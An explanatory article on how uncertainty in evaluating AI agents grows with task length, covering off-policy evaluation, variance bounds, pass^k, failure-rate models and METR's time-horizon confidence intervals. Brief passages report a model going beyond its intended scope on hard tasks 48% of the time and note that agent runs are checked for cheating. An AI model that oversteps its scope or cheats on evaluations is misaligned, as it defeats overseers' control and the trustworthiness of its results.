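# How uncertainty in evaluating AI agents grows with the length of their tasks

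## What is estimated, and three meanings of "horizon"

Evaluating an AI agent means using a limited number of recorded runs to estimate how well a system that takes many actions in a row will do its job. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, call this policy evaluation. These estimates are always uncertain. With some methods, the uncertainty grows so fast with the number of actions that records of long tasks become nearly useless, while with others it hardly grows.

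Suppose a company has logged 10,000 runs of last month's coding agent, and an evaluator wants to know a new version's success rate on the same kind of task. The evaluator could run the new version, say 100 times, and count the successes, or estimate the rate from the 10,000 logged runs. Using the logged runs requires no new data collection, but they come from a different agent.

### Runs, policies and values

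In a run, the agent looks at its situation (for example, the files in a repository and the output of the last command) and takes an action, such as an edit or a shell command. The action changes the situation, and the loop repeats. H is the number of decisions the agent takes in one run, and n is the number of runs. Reinforcement-learning papers call H the horizon, though "episode length" is less ambiguous. Real runs stop at different points, so *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) treats a run that ends early as if it stayed in a final state, with no further reward, until step H.

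A reward is a number that scores one step. For the coding agent, it might be 0 at every step except the last, where it is 1 if the finished code passes a set of hidden tests. The return is the total reward of one run. The trajectory is the full record of the run's situations, actions and rewards, in order. Returns vary from run to run because the tasks differ and the agent chooses partly at random. The value is the average return over all the runs the agent might make. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is the success rate.

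A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A fixed agent is a policy, and for agents built on language models, the policy depends on more than the model. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it combines each model with a scaffold, software that supplies tools and manages the interaction loop. Changing the scaffold or the system prompt changes the policy, even if the model stays the same. The target policy, π, is the agent whose value the evaluator wants to estimate, and the behaviour policy, μ, is the agent that produced the logs. In the example, π is this month's version and μ is last month's.

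Much of the theory assumes a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A robot in a maze fits this model well, because where it goes next depends only on the square it stands on and the direction it picks. Language-model agents fit it less well. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that never sees the full state of its environment. The agent receives partial observations and chooses each action based on its history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, an observation is the current web page together with the instruction, and an action is text that triggers a search or a click. The robot can return to a square, or reach it by several routes, but the agent's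 history never repeats within a run because it only gets longer.

### How far off an estimate can be

If the evaluator runs the new version 100 times and it succeeds 60 times, the estimated success rate is 0.60. The variance of a random quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. For a success-or-failure outcome with success probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is about 0.24 here. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n, giving 0.0024. The square root of that, about 0.049, is the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the estimate. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side, from 0.50 to 0.70. If evaluators repeated this process many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true success rate. Quadrupling the runs to 400 would halve the interval's width.

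Besides random error, an estimate can have bias, the part of the error that stays the same however many runs there are. Suppose last month's agent succeeded in 5,200 of its 10,000 logged runs. The standard error is 0.005 and the interval runs from 0.51 to 0.53, so the estimate for that agent is precise. But if the new version's true rate is 0.60, the old average is 0.08 too low as an estimate for the new version, and a million more logs from the old agent would not reduce this bias. The mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, combines both kinds of error. It is about 0.0064 for the 10,000 old runs and 0.0024 for the 100 new ones.

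The assumed 8-point gap between versions is, if anything, small. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it described a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Averaging Sol's logs to predict Astra's behaviour on that test would have produced an estimate 48 points too high, with a narrow interval around it.

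### Steps, human hours and running time

People who discuss long tasks use "horizon" for at least three quantities. One is the episode length H, which is the number of decisions in an episode. Another is METR's time horizon, the best-known figure, which is measured in human working time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. To compute it, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, but it is easy to misread as the length of time an agent can work alone. One of the paper's main authors put that misreading first in a list of clarifications on METR's website in January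 2026, and described the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate.

METR still bases its measurements on how long tasks take people. Its latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

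These human hours cannot be converted into steps at a fixed rate. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, and METR attributes much of the difference to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write code in one go that a person would build up by trial and error. Difficulty also does not rise steadily with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

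Then there is the time an agent actually runs once people are using it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or met an interruption. The median was about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile the duration rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model of that period, was nearly five hours, and the two numbers do not conflict, since one is a running time and the other a measure of difficulty. (There is a further trap in the vocabulary. Anthropic calls each of these stretches of work a "turn", and one of them may contain many tool calls. For Liu and colleagues a turn is a single observation followed by a single action.)

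Measured all three ways, a task might take a programmer five hours and an agent 80 decisions and 25 minutes. Running the agent on servers twice as fast would shorten the 25 minutes, and timing a more skilled programmer would shorten the five hours, but neither would change the number of decisions.

The theorems about variance concern the number of decisions, which is 80 here. At each decision, the old agent and the new one may choose differently, and the accumulated differences can ruin an estimate based on old logs. The formulas use neither the elapsed time nor the human baseline.

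### The agent's own runs or another agent's logs

On-policy evaluation estimates an agent's value from its own runs, while off-policy evaluation uses the runs of a different agent. On-policy evaluation is so much simpler that using the off-policy kind needs a justification, and the usual one is that new runs take too many resources. A single METR evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, six for each task. In theory the runs should finish in about a day, but METR says the process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating. New versions also arrive quickly. METR added GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 within ten weeks in early 2026, according to its update log.

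Risk is the other reason. An agent tested in a real environment can take irreversible actions, as Liu and colleagues point out. Li and colleagues give the example of an updated self-driving system, which would need extensive road testing across traffic and terrain before anyone knew how good it was. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) argues for working from existing data wherever possible, because trying out an unproven policy in medicine or finance may be unsafe or even illegal.

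Logs from the old agent must be corrected before they can be used to evaluate the new one. The classical correction gives each logged run an importance weight, which is the probability of its actions under the new agent's policy π divided by their probability under the old agent's policy μ. Runs that the new agent would have been more likely to produce count for more, and the others count for less. This removes the bias if the logs have coverage, meaning that every state and action the new agent reaches appears in them often enough. If this month's agent regularly uses a debugger that last month's agent never opened, reweighting last month's runs cannot show what happens after it does. Li and colleagues call such regions audit blind spots, and collecting more logs from the old agent does not remove them.

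### The question and the short answer

Suppose an evaluator has n runs of H decisions each. The question is how the mean squared error of the best available estimate of π's value grows with H, or how many runs it takes to keep that error constant as H increases. Exponential growth means that each additional step multiplies the number of runs needed by some factor greater than one. Under polynomial growth, that number rises like a power of H, so doubling the length of the task multiplies it by, say, four or eight.

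If the runs come from π itself, the uncertainty in a success rate stays bounded as tasks get longer. A success-or-failure outcome has a variance of at most 1/4, so 100 independent runs give a standard error of at most 0.05 whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand, though longer runs take more time to produce. When the return sums rewards from every step, its range grows with H, and its variance can grow too, but no faster than H².

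If the runs come from μ and the evaluator reweights whole trajectories, each weight is a product with one factor per decision, and its variance generally grows exponentially with H. Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, avoid the product by comparing how often the two policies are in each state at each step. The growth is then polynomial if there are few enough states for the same ones to recur across runs and the logs cover them. In that setting, Yin and colleagues give a mean squared error of order H³/n for one such estimator and H²/n for a better one, multiplied by constants that measure how far the two policies differ. However, *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that for a finite number of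 steps the newer estimators do not always have lower variance than plain reweighting, and gives conditions under which they do.

*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) constructs an example that shows how bad the exponential case can be. An agent moves along one of two corridors that look identical, and its chance of a reward at the end is 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other. At each step it can continue or pass through a gate that puts it in a corridor of its choosing. The target policy always continues, so its value depends on which corridor the first move leads to, which the evaluator does not know. A logged run is informative only if the old agent never used a gate. To estimate the value within 1/8 with 90% confidence, the best possible estimator needs 43 logged runs when H is 4 and 143,982 when H is 24. On average, only about six of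 those 143,982 runs are informative. Seven fresh runs of the target policy would be enough at any length.

An evaluator with 10,000 logged runs would have enough for 16 steps, which require 5,618, but too few for 20, which require 28,441. Jajoo's corridors are a worst case, and evaluations based on real coding logs may need far fewer runs. But the old agent in the example visits each corridor at least a third of the time at every step after the first, so checking that the logs reach every hidden state often enough would not have revealed the problem.

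## Running the agent itself

If an agent succeeds with probability p, the success rate estimated from n of its own runs has variance p(1 − p)/n. This is largest when p = 1/2, so it cannot exceed 1/(4n), however long the episodes are. The same limit applies to the variance of the average score when runs earn partial credit, provided every score lies between 0 and 1. An agent's scores on the same task can vary across much of that range. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on professional office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run of an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 in another.

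If the return is the sum of H rewards, each between 0 and 1, the variance of a single run's return is at most H²/4. It reaches this bound only if half the runs earn the full reward at every step and the other half earn nothing. If the rewards are independent, the variance is at most H/4. Even in the worst case, the standard error for a fixed number of runs grows only in proportion to H. The largest possible return is H, so the worst-case error as a share of that maximum does not depend on H.

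### Where the variance of a run comes from

It may seem odd that thousands of random choices can add up to no more uncertainty than one coin flip. The law of total variance, which splits a quantity's variance into the part that some piece of information explains and the part that remains, shows why. Take a single task. Let G be the return of a run, and let M_t be the average return over all the ways the run could continue, given everything that has happened up to step t. Then M_0 is the value, and M_H is G itself, because nothing is left to chance. Write D_t = M_t − M_(t−1) for the amount by which step t changes this forecast. The changes add up to the total surprise:

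G − M_0 = D_1 + D_2 + … + D_H

Seen from step t − 1, D_t averages zero, since if one could expect the forecast to rise, it would already be higher. Any two of the changes therefore have zero covariance. Squaring both sides and averaging leaves only the squared terms:

Var(G) = E(D_1²) + E(D_2²) + … + E(D_H²)

Each term is the variance that one step adds through the agent's random choice and the environment's response. The derivation doesn't require a Markov decision process, so it also applies to agents that act on their whole transcript.

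Suppose an agent gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.99, and one failure ruins the run. The forecast probability of success starts at 0.99^100, or 0.366. It rises by about 1% of its value with every successful step and drops to zero at the first failure. The first step adds 0.0014 to the variance and the last adds 0.0037. The total over all 100 steps is p(1 − p) = 0.366 × 0.634 = 0.232. For 200 steps the total is only 0.116, even though twice as many steps contribute. The forecast starts between 0 and 1 and must end at 0 or 1, which limits how much it can move in total.

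In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests, and examined where repeated runs diverged. Two runs on the same issue typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. In one pair, at a sampling setting that should in theory remove all randomness, the transcripts matched for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the issue.

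Bjarnason and colleagues expect such cascades to amplify variance as tasks get longer. That is plausible for the transcripts, but the variance of a pass-or-fail score still cannot exceed 1/4, and it falls if longer tasks push p towards zero.

### What longer runs cost

With a fixed budget of B steps, an evaluator can run a task of H steps n = B/H times. The standard error of a success rate p is then √(p(1 − p)H/B), which grows with the square root of H. At p = 0.6, a budget of 8,000 steps allows 100 runs of an 80-step task and gives a standard error of 0.049. If the task takes 320 steps, the same budget allows 25 runs and the standard error doubles to 0.098. Getting back to 0.049 takes 32,000 steps. The number of steps needed for a given precision therefore grows linearly with H, not exponentially.

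Agents already use many tokens and tool calls on tasks of moderate length. The 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified used 25.58 billion tokens and 1.88 million tool calls, or about 426,000 tokens and 31 calls per run.

### More tasks or more repeats

So far the task has been fixed. An evaluator who wants to know how an agent performs on a whole class of tasks also has to draw some tasks from that class, and the draw adds one more term to the sum above. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out this split for question-and-answer tests of language models. With n independently drawn tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

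(Var(x) + E(σ²)/K)/n

where x is the success probability of a task and σ² its run-to-run variance. Repeats shrink only the second part.

In Miller's example, the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The task-to-task part of the variance is then 1/12 and the run-to-run part is 1/6, so repeats can remove at most two-thirds of the total. With 400 runs, an evaluator gets a standard error of 0.025 from 400 different tasks, but 0.035 from 100 tasks with four runs each. Spending all 400 runs on a single task gives 0.29, because the evaluator learns almost nothing about the other tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used a single-task design, with 52 runs of one coding task for each pairing compared. That design is suitable for studying how much identical runs differ, but not for ranking agents on coding in general.

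Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks. Miller recomputed the standard error for a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and it tripled once he accounted for questions sharing a passage.

On SWE-bench Verified, the agents' scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten identical evaluations, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. From this, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% probability takes about nine evaluations per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. Their calculation covers only the variation between runs on the same 500 issues. One of their agents, DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold, averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If all issues were equally hard for it, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.1 points.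 The smaller figure implies that about half the total variance comes from rerunning the same issues and half from which issues are in the set, so even unlimited repeats would leave a standard error of about 1.5 points on how well the agent handles issues of this kind. Comparing two agents task by task on the same issues removes some of that uncertainty if the same issues tend to be hard for both.

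In METR's data, differences between tasks account for even more of the variation in outcomes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis, which found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the agent either always solved the task or never did. If outcomes were independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

### Success on every attempt

A success rate of 60% might belong to an agent that always solves 60% of the tasks and never the rest, or to one that solves every task 60% of the time. The measure pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, tells them apart. For the first agent it is 60% at every k. For the second it is 0.6^k, which is below 8% at k = 5. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.)

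To estimate pass^k, the evaluator runs the agent m times on each task, with m at least k, and counts the successes. The evaluator then calculates the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes, and averages this share over tasks. For a task with 7 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups contain only successes, or 8.3%. Raising 0.7 to the fifth power would give 16.8%, and estimates made this way are too high on average.

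DeepSWE-preview had a success rate of 34.4%, a pass^5 of 15.5% and a pass@5 of 52.9%. Devstral-2, a stronger model on a different scaffold, had a success rate of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If every issue had been equally hard, pass^5 would have been 0.5% for the first agent and 10% for the second. Both agents are therefore more consistent than their averages suggest, because many of their failures are on issues they rarely solve. For a user who needs the same job done every day, pass^k is a more relevant measure than the average.

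### Success rates that shrink with length

The ceiling on variance limits absolute error. Relative error, the standard error divided by p, equals √((1 − p)/(np)) and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Keeping it at 10% takes n = 100(1 − p)/p runs. If p stays at 0.6, that is 67 runs, however long the task.

Suppose each step succeeds with probability q, so a run of H steps succeeds with probability p = q^H. At q = 0.99 and H = 100, p is 0.366 and the evaluator needs about 173 runs. At H = 1,000, p is about 0.000043 and the evaluator needs about 2.3 million. Each further 100 steps multiplies that number by about 2.7. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with H even though the agent produces all the data itself.

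How much that matters depends on the decision. A hundred runs of the 1,000-step task will almost certainly all fail, which puts p below about 3% and is enough to decide against deploying the agent for the job. But the evaluator could not tell whether a new version was ten times as likely to succeed. The same arithmetic applies to rare disasters if p is the probability of a disaster.

### Is the failure rate constant?

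The formula q^H assumes that every step carries the same independent risk of error and that no mistake can be repaired. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives from these assumptions that the success rate falls to s after ln(s)/ln(q) steps. It falls to 50% after 69 steps at q = 0.99 and after 693 at q = 0.999, so small gains in accuracy per step would allow much longer tasks.

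*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same idea to METR's data, measuring task length in human working time instead of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need, its 50% time horizon is a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success probability. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord found that this curve, which has one free parameter, fitted roughly as well as METR's two-parameter curve. However, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than the three times that a constant failure rate predicts.

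By February 2026 Ord had given up the constant rate and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted another analyst's fits of the Weibull curve, on which the success probability at length t is exp(−(t/s)^k). The parameter s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant during a task if k = 1 and falls if k is below 1. (This k is unrelated to the k in pass^k.) The estimates of k for agents clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for humans was about 0.37. Horizon ratios of four to six correspond to values of k between about 0.8 and 0.6, so the two findings agree.

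In a March 2026 comparison, however, METR found that the Weibull curve predicted results on held-out groups of tasks about as well as the usual logistic curve, so the data do not favor the Weibull curve over the logistic. Ord noted that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate, and called horizons at that level of reliability deeply uncertain.

A failure rate that falls across a set of tasks is also weak evidence about how the rate changes within a single task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 2% risk of failure per step and the other half carry 0.1%, and neither risk ever changes. The overall failure rate starts at 1.05% per step. By step 200, nearly all runs on the hard tasks have failed, and the rate among the surviving runs is 0.14%. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao proved that, if difficulty varies freely between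 tasks, a Weibull fit with exponent 0.6 is compatible with any within-task exponent of 0.6 or more, including those for which the failure rate rises. In Zhao's simulation, tasks with constant failure rates but varying difficulty produced a fitted exponent of 0.53.

Repeated runs of the same task help because they share its difficulty. With a constant failure rate, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of an equally hard two-hour task. For a general exponent k, the equivalent single task is 2^(1/k) times as long, so comparing the pass^2 curve with the ordinary success curve gives an estimate of k. The failure rate falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. When Zhao applied this to METR's runs, none of the main analyses gave a confidence interval entirely below 1. For the strongest models, most intervals were entirely above 1, including all five in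 METR's older data and nine of ten in the newer. But when Zhao used only the newer tasks that people had been timed completing, none of the ten intervals was entirely above 1, so the evidence for a rising rate is fragile. It also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

### Clustered errors and recovery

Labels for individual steps give more direct evidence. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this gap must again reflect differences between tasks, since a hard task produces more wrong steps whether or not the previous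 step was correct. Taken at face value, though, the figures imply that errors cluster, which leaves more runs without any. At the software engineering rates, nearly 5% of steps are wrong in the long run, and a 28-step run has a 43% chance of containing no error, compared with 25% if the same share of errors occurred independently.

Agents can still complete a task after making a mistake. After the first mistake, they solved the task in 30.5% of runs overall, but the rate was 72% in software engineering, where failing tests expose errors, and 19% in computer use. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, counted how often agents undid the error itself. Agents undid 54.8% of errors on desktop and browser tasks and 32.8% on a separate set of web tasks, typically within two or three steps. Runs that repaired all their errors completed the task 60.0% of the time, compared with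 20.6% for runs that repaired none and 18.0% for runs that repaired only some.

Recovery looks worse in workflows of more than 60 steps. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) had agents resume their own failed runs partway through, without hints, and even the strongest agent failed to recover in more than 76% of cases. Most of the original errors were bad decisions that triggered no warning on the screen. Starting from failed runs selects for errors that the agent had already missed once, so the figure overstates how often agents fail to recover in general.

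Errors can also make later steps harder. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were just as susceptible. Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect.

Reasoning models have a different problem, in that a longer task can make them worse at its early steps. Zhao asked one, Qwen3-8B, to compute a chain of numbers, each from the one before by a multiplication and an addition. On 100 chains with eight runs each, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 when the chain continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop at 48 and 96 steps. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of coefficients in the prompt,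 although they added only 144 tokens. The task involves no tools or environment, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But the effect violates the assumption behind q^H that q doesn't depend on H. If the failure rate were constant, a model that completed 87% of 24-step chains would complete at least 76% of 48-step chains. Zhao's figures imply that Qwen3-8B completed at most 22% of them.

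## Why confidence intervals widen on long-task benchmarks

METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, measured in February 2026, had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model and had to extrapolate a curve beyond them. The width does not come from multiplying importance weights, because METR runs every agent it evaluates instead of reweighting another agent's logs. The variance of its success rates therefore stays bounded however long the tasks are.

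### From runs to a time horizon

The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take people about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks with the same instructions as the agents, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The ordinary mean would be about 25% higher. For 29% of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

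Each agent then attempts every task several times, typically six or eight. To the results METR fits the curve

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time for a task, p is the agent's predicted chance of success, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed results most likely, and gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size so that large families do not dominate. The same two parameters fix the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β).

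METR computes the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with replacement, then tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the values of h form the interval. This interval shows how much the horizon might change if METR had collected a different set of similar tasks. The method assumes that the human times are exact and that the logistic shape is correct.

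### From an error in the success rate to an error in hours

At t = h, the success rate falls by β/4 for each unit of log t. Dividing an error in the success rate by β/4, which is a small number, gives the error in log h. With β = 0.6 and a standard error of 0.1, the error in log h is 0.1/0.15, or 0.67, so the horizon is uncertain by a factor of e^0.67, about 1.9, in each direction. At two standard errors the factor is 3.8, so a horizon of 5 hours would have an interval from 1.3 to 19 hours. β = 0.6 is realistic, since METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, which implies almost exactly that value.

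Running 25 independent tasks near the horizon once each gives a standard error of 0.1. Repeating the same tasks reduces it only a little. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third, running each of the 25 tasks eight times reduces the standard error from 0.100 to 0.084, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.082. Running 100 tasks eight times each would reduce it to 0.042.

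When an agent's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, uncertainty about the slope of the fitted curve also widens the interval. Suppose the data show reliably that an agent solves 80% of one-hour tasks, but include hardly any tasks long enough for it to fail most of the time. Its 50% horizon is then 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the slope. That is 7.2 hours if β is 0.7, 10 hours if β is 0.6 and 16 hours if β is 0.5. Lowering the slope from 0.6 by 0.1 therefore adds 6 hours, while raising it by 0.1 removes only about 3, which helps explain why METR's intervals extend further upwards than downwards.

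### The published intervals

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025 with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original study's main authors wrote for METR the next month that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

Later that January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimate for Opus 4.5 became 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. The upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The interval narrowed even though the suite had more long tasks, which suggests that the length of the tasks was not what widened the intervals.

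| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 3.3 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12.5 |

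All of these estimates use the enlarged suite. The first five date from January, before METR corrected a fitting mistake in March that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The interval is proportionally narrowest for o3, whose horizon lies well inside the range of task lengths.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) of METR counted 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated human times above eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. The five it never solved provide little evidence for estimating the upper end of the confidence interval. In a post quoted by the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR stressed that the organisation was serious in calling the result "extremely noisy".

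On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon results, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A success rate from five independent tasks, with one run each, has a standard error of up to 0.22. At β = 0.6, an error of that size changes the estimated time horizon by a factor of 4.4 in either direction, and a 95% interval is wider still because it spans about two standard errors on each side.

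### Which tasks are in the suite

In a March 2026 research note on the sources of uncertainty, METR's Alexander Barry put the choice of tasks first. Task choice often shifts a time horizon estimate by a factor of two in either direction, and it is the only large source of uncertainty that the bootstrap already covers.

About 15% of the tasks are public. When Barry left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that contributes five tasks to the suite. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Barry concluded that the drop probably just shows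 how much a few tasks can matter. In December 2025, the blogger shash42 had similarly argued in *How to game the METR plot* that a model could gain a much longer horizon by getting the longest RE-Bench tasks right through luck or overfitting.

The bootstrap can only draw from tasks that METR already has, so the interval does not cover other kinds of work. In visual computer use, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a comparison by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On real work at an 80% success rate, Naam put the horizon at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. These gaps are larger than the whole width of the Opus 4.6 interval. They concern which kinds of work the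 suite represents, so a larger sample of similar tasks would not close them.

### The shape of the curve

Agents occasionally fail even very short tasks, where the logistic curve predicts almost certain success. A few failures where the predicted success rate is 99.9% count heavily against the fit, so the fitted curve becomes flatter. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

Barry demonstrated this by changing the Opus 4.6 data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change improved some results and worsened none, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

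Barry also tried other curves, including one with success capped at 99.5%, one with thicker tails, the Weibull curve that generalises the half-life model, and several that assume no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable curves differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of these curves lowered the 50% horizon estimates for recent models, by up to 35%, but the estimates generally stayed within the published intervals. A logistic curve with one slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information.

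In their October 2026 re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian started from that shared-slope curve but let difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line. A second version also let tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Both versions predicted held-out task families better than the baseline on all 12 of their measures. For some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals, because human time is a poor predictor of difficulty in that range. For the strongest models, all three fits gave nearly the same results, so a more flexible curve corrects estimates for older models more than for newer ones. It also cannot show how difficulty changes beyond 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it keeps rising at the same rate.

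The 80% horizon is also ambiguous. Zhao describes an analysis by Jonas Moss that distinguishes the average success rate over all tasks of a given length from the success rate on a task of typical difficulty for that length. The average falls more gradually as tasks get longer because it mixes easy tasks with hard ones. The choice between these rates changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Someone assigning an agent a random two-hour task needs the average, while someone who knows the task is of typical difficulty could use the rate for typical tasks.

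### How long the tasks take people

METR's confidence intervals don't include errors in the human completion times, and Barry was least certain about those times. In Barry's analysis, 80% of individual human times were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, so METR estimated the times for the rest.

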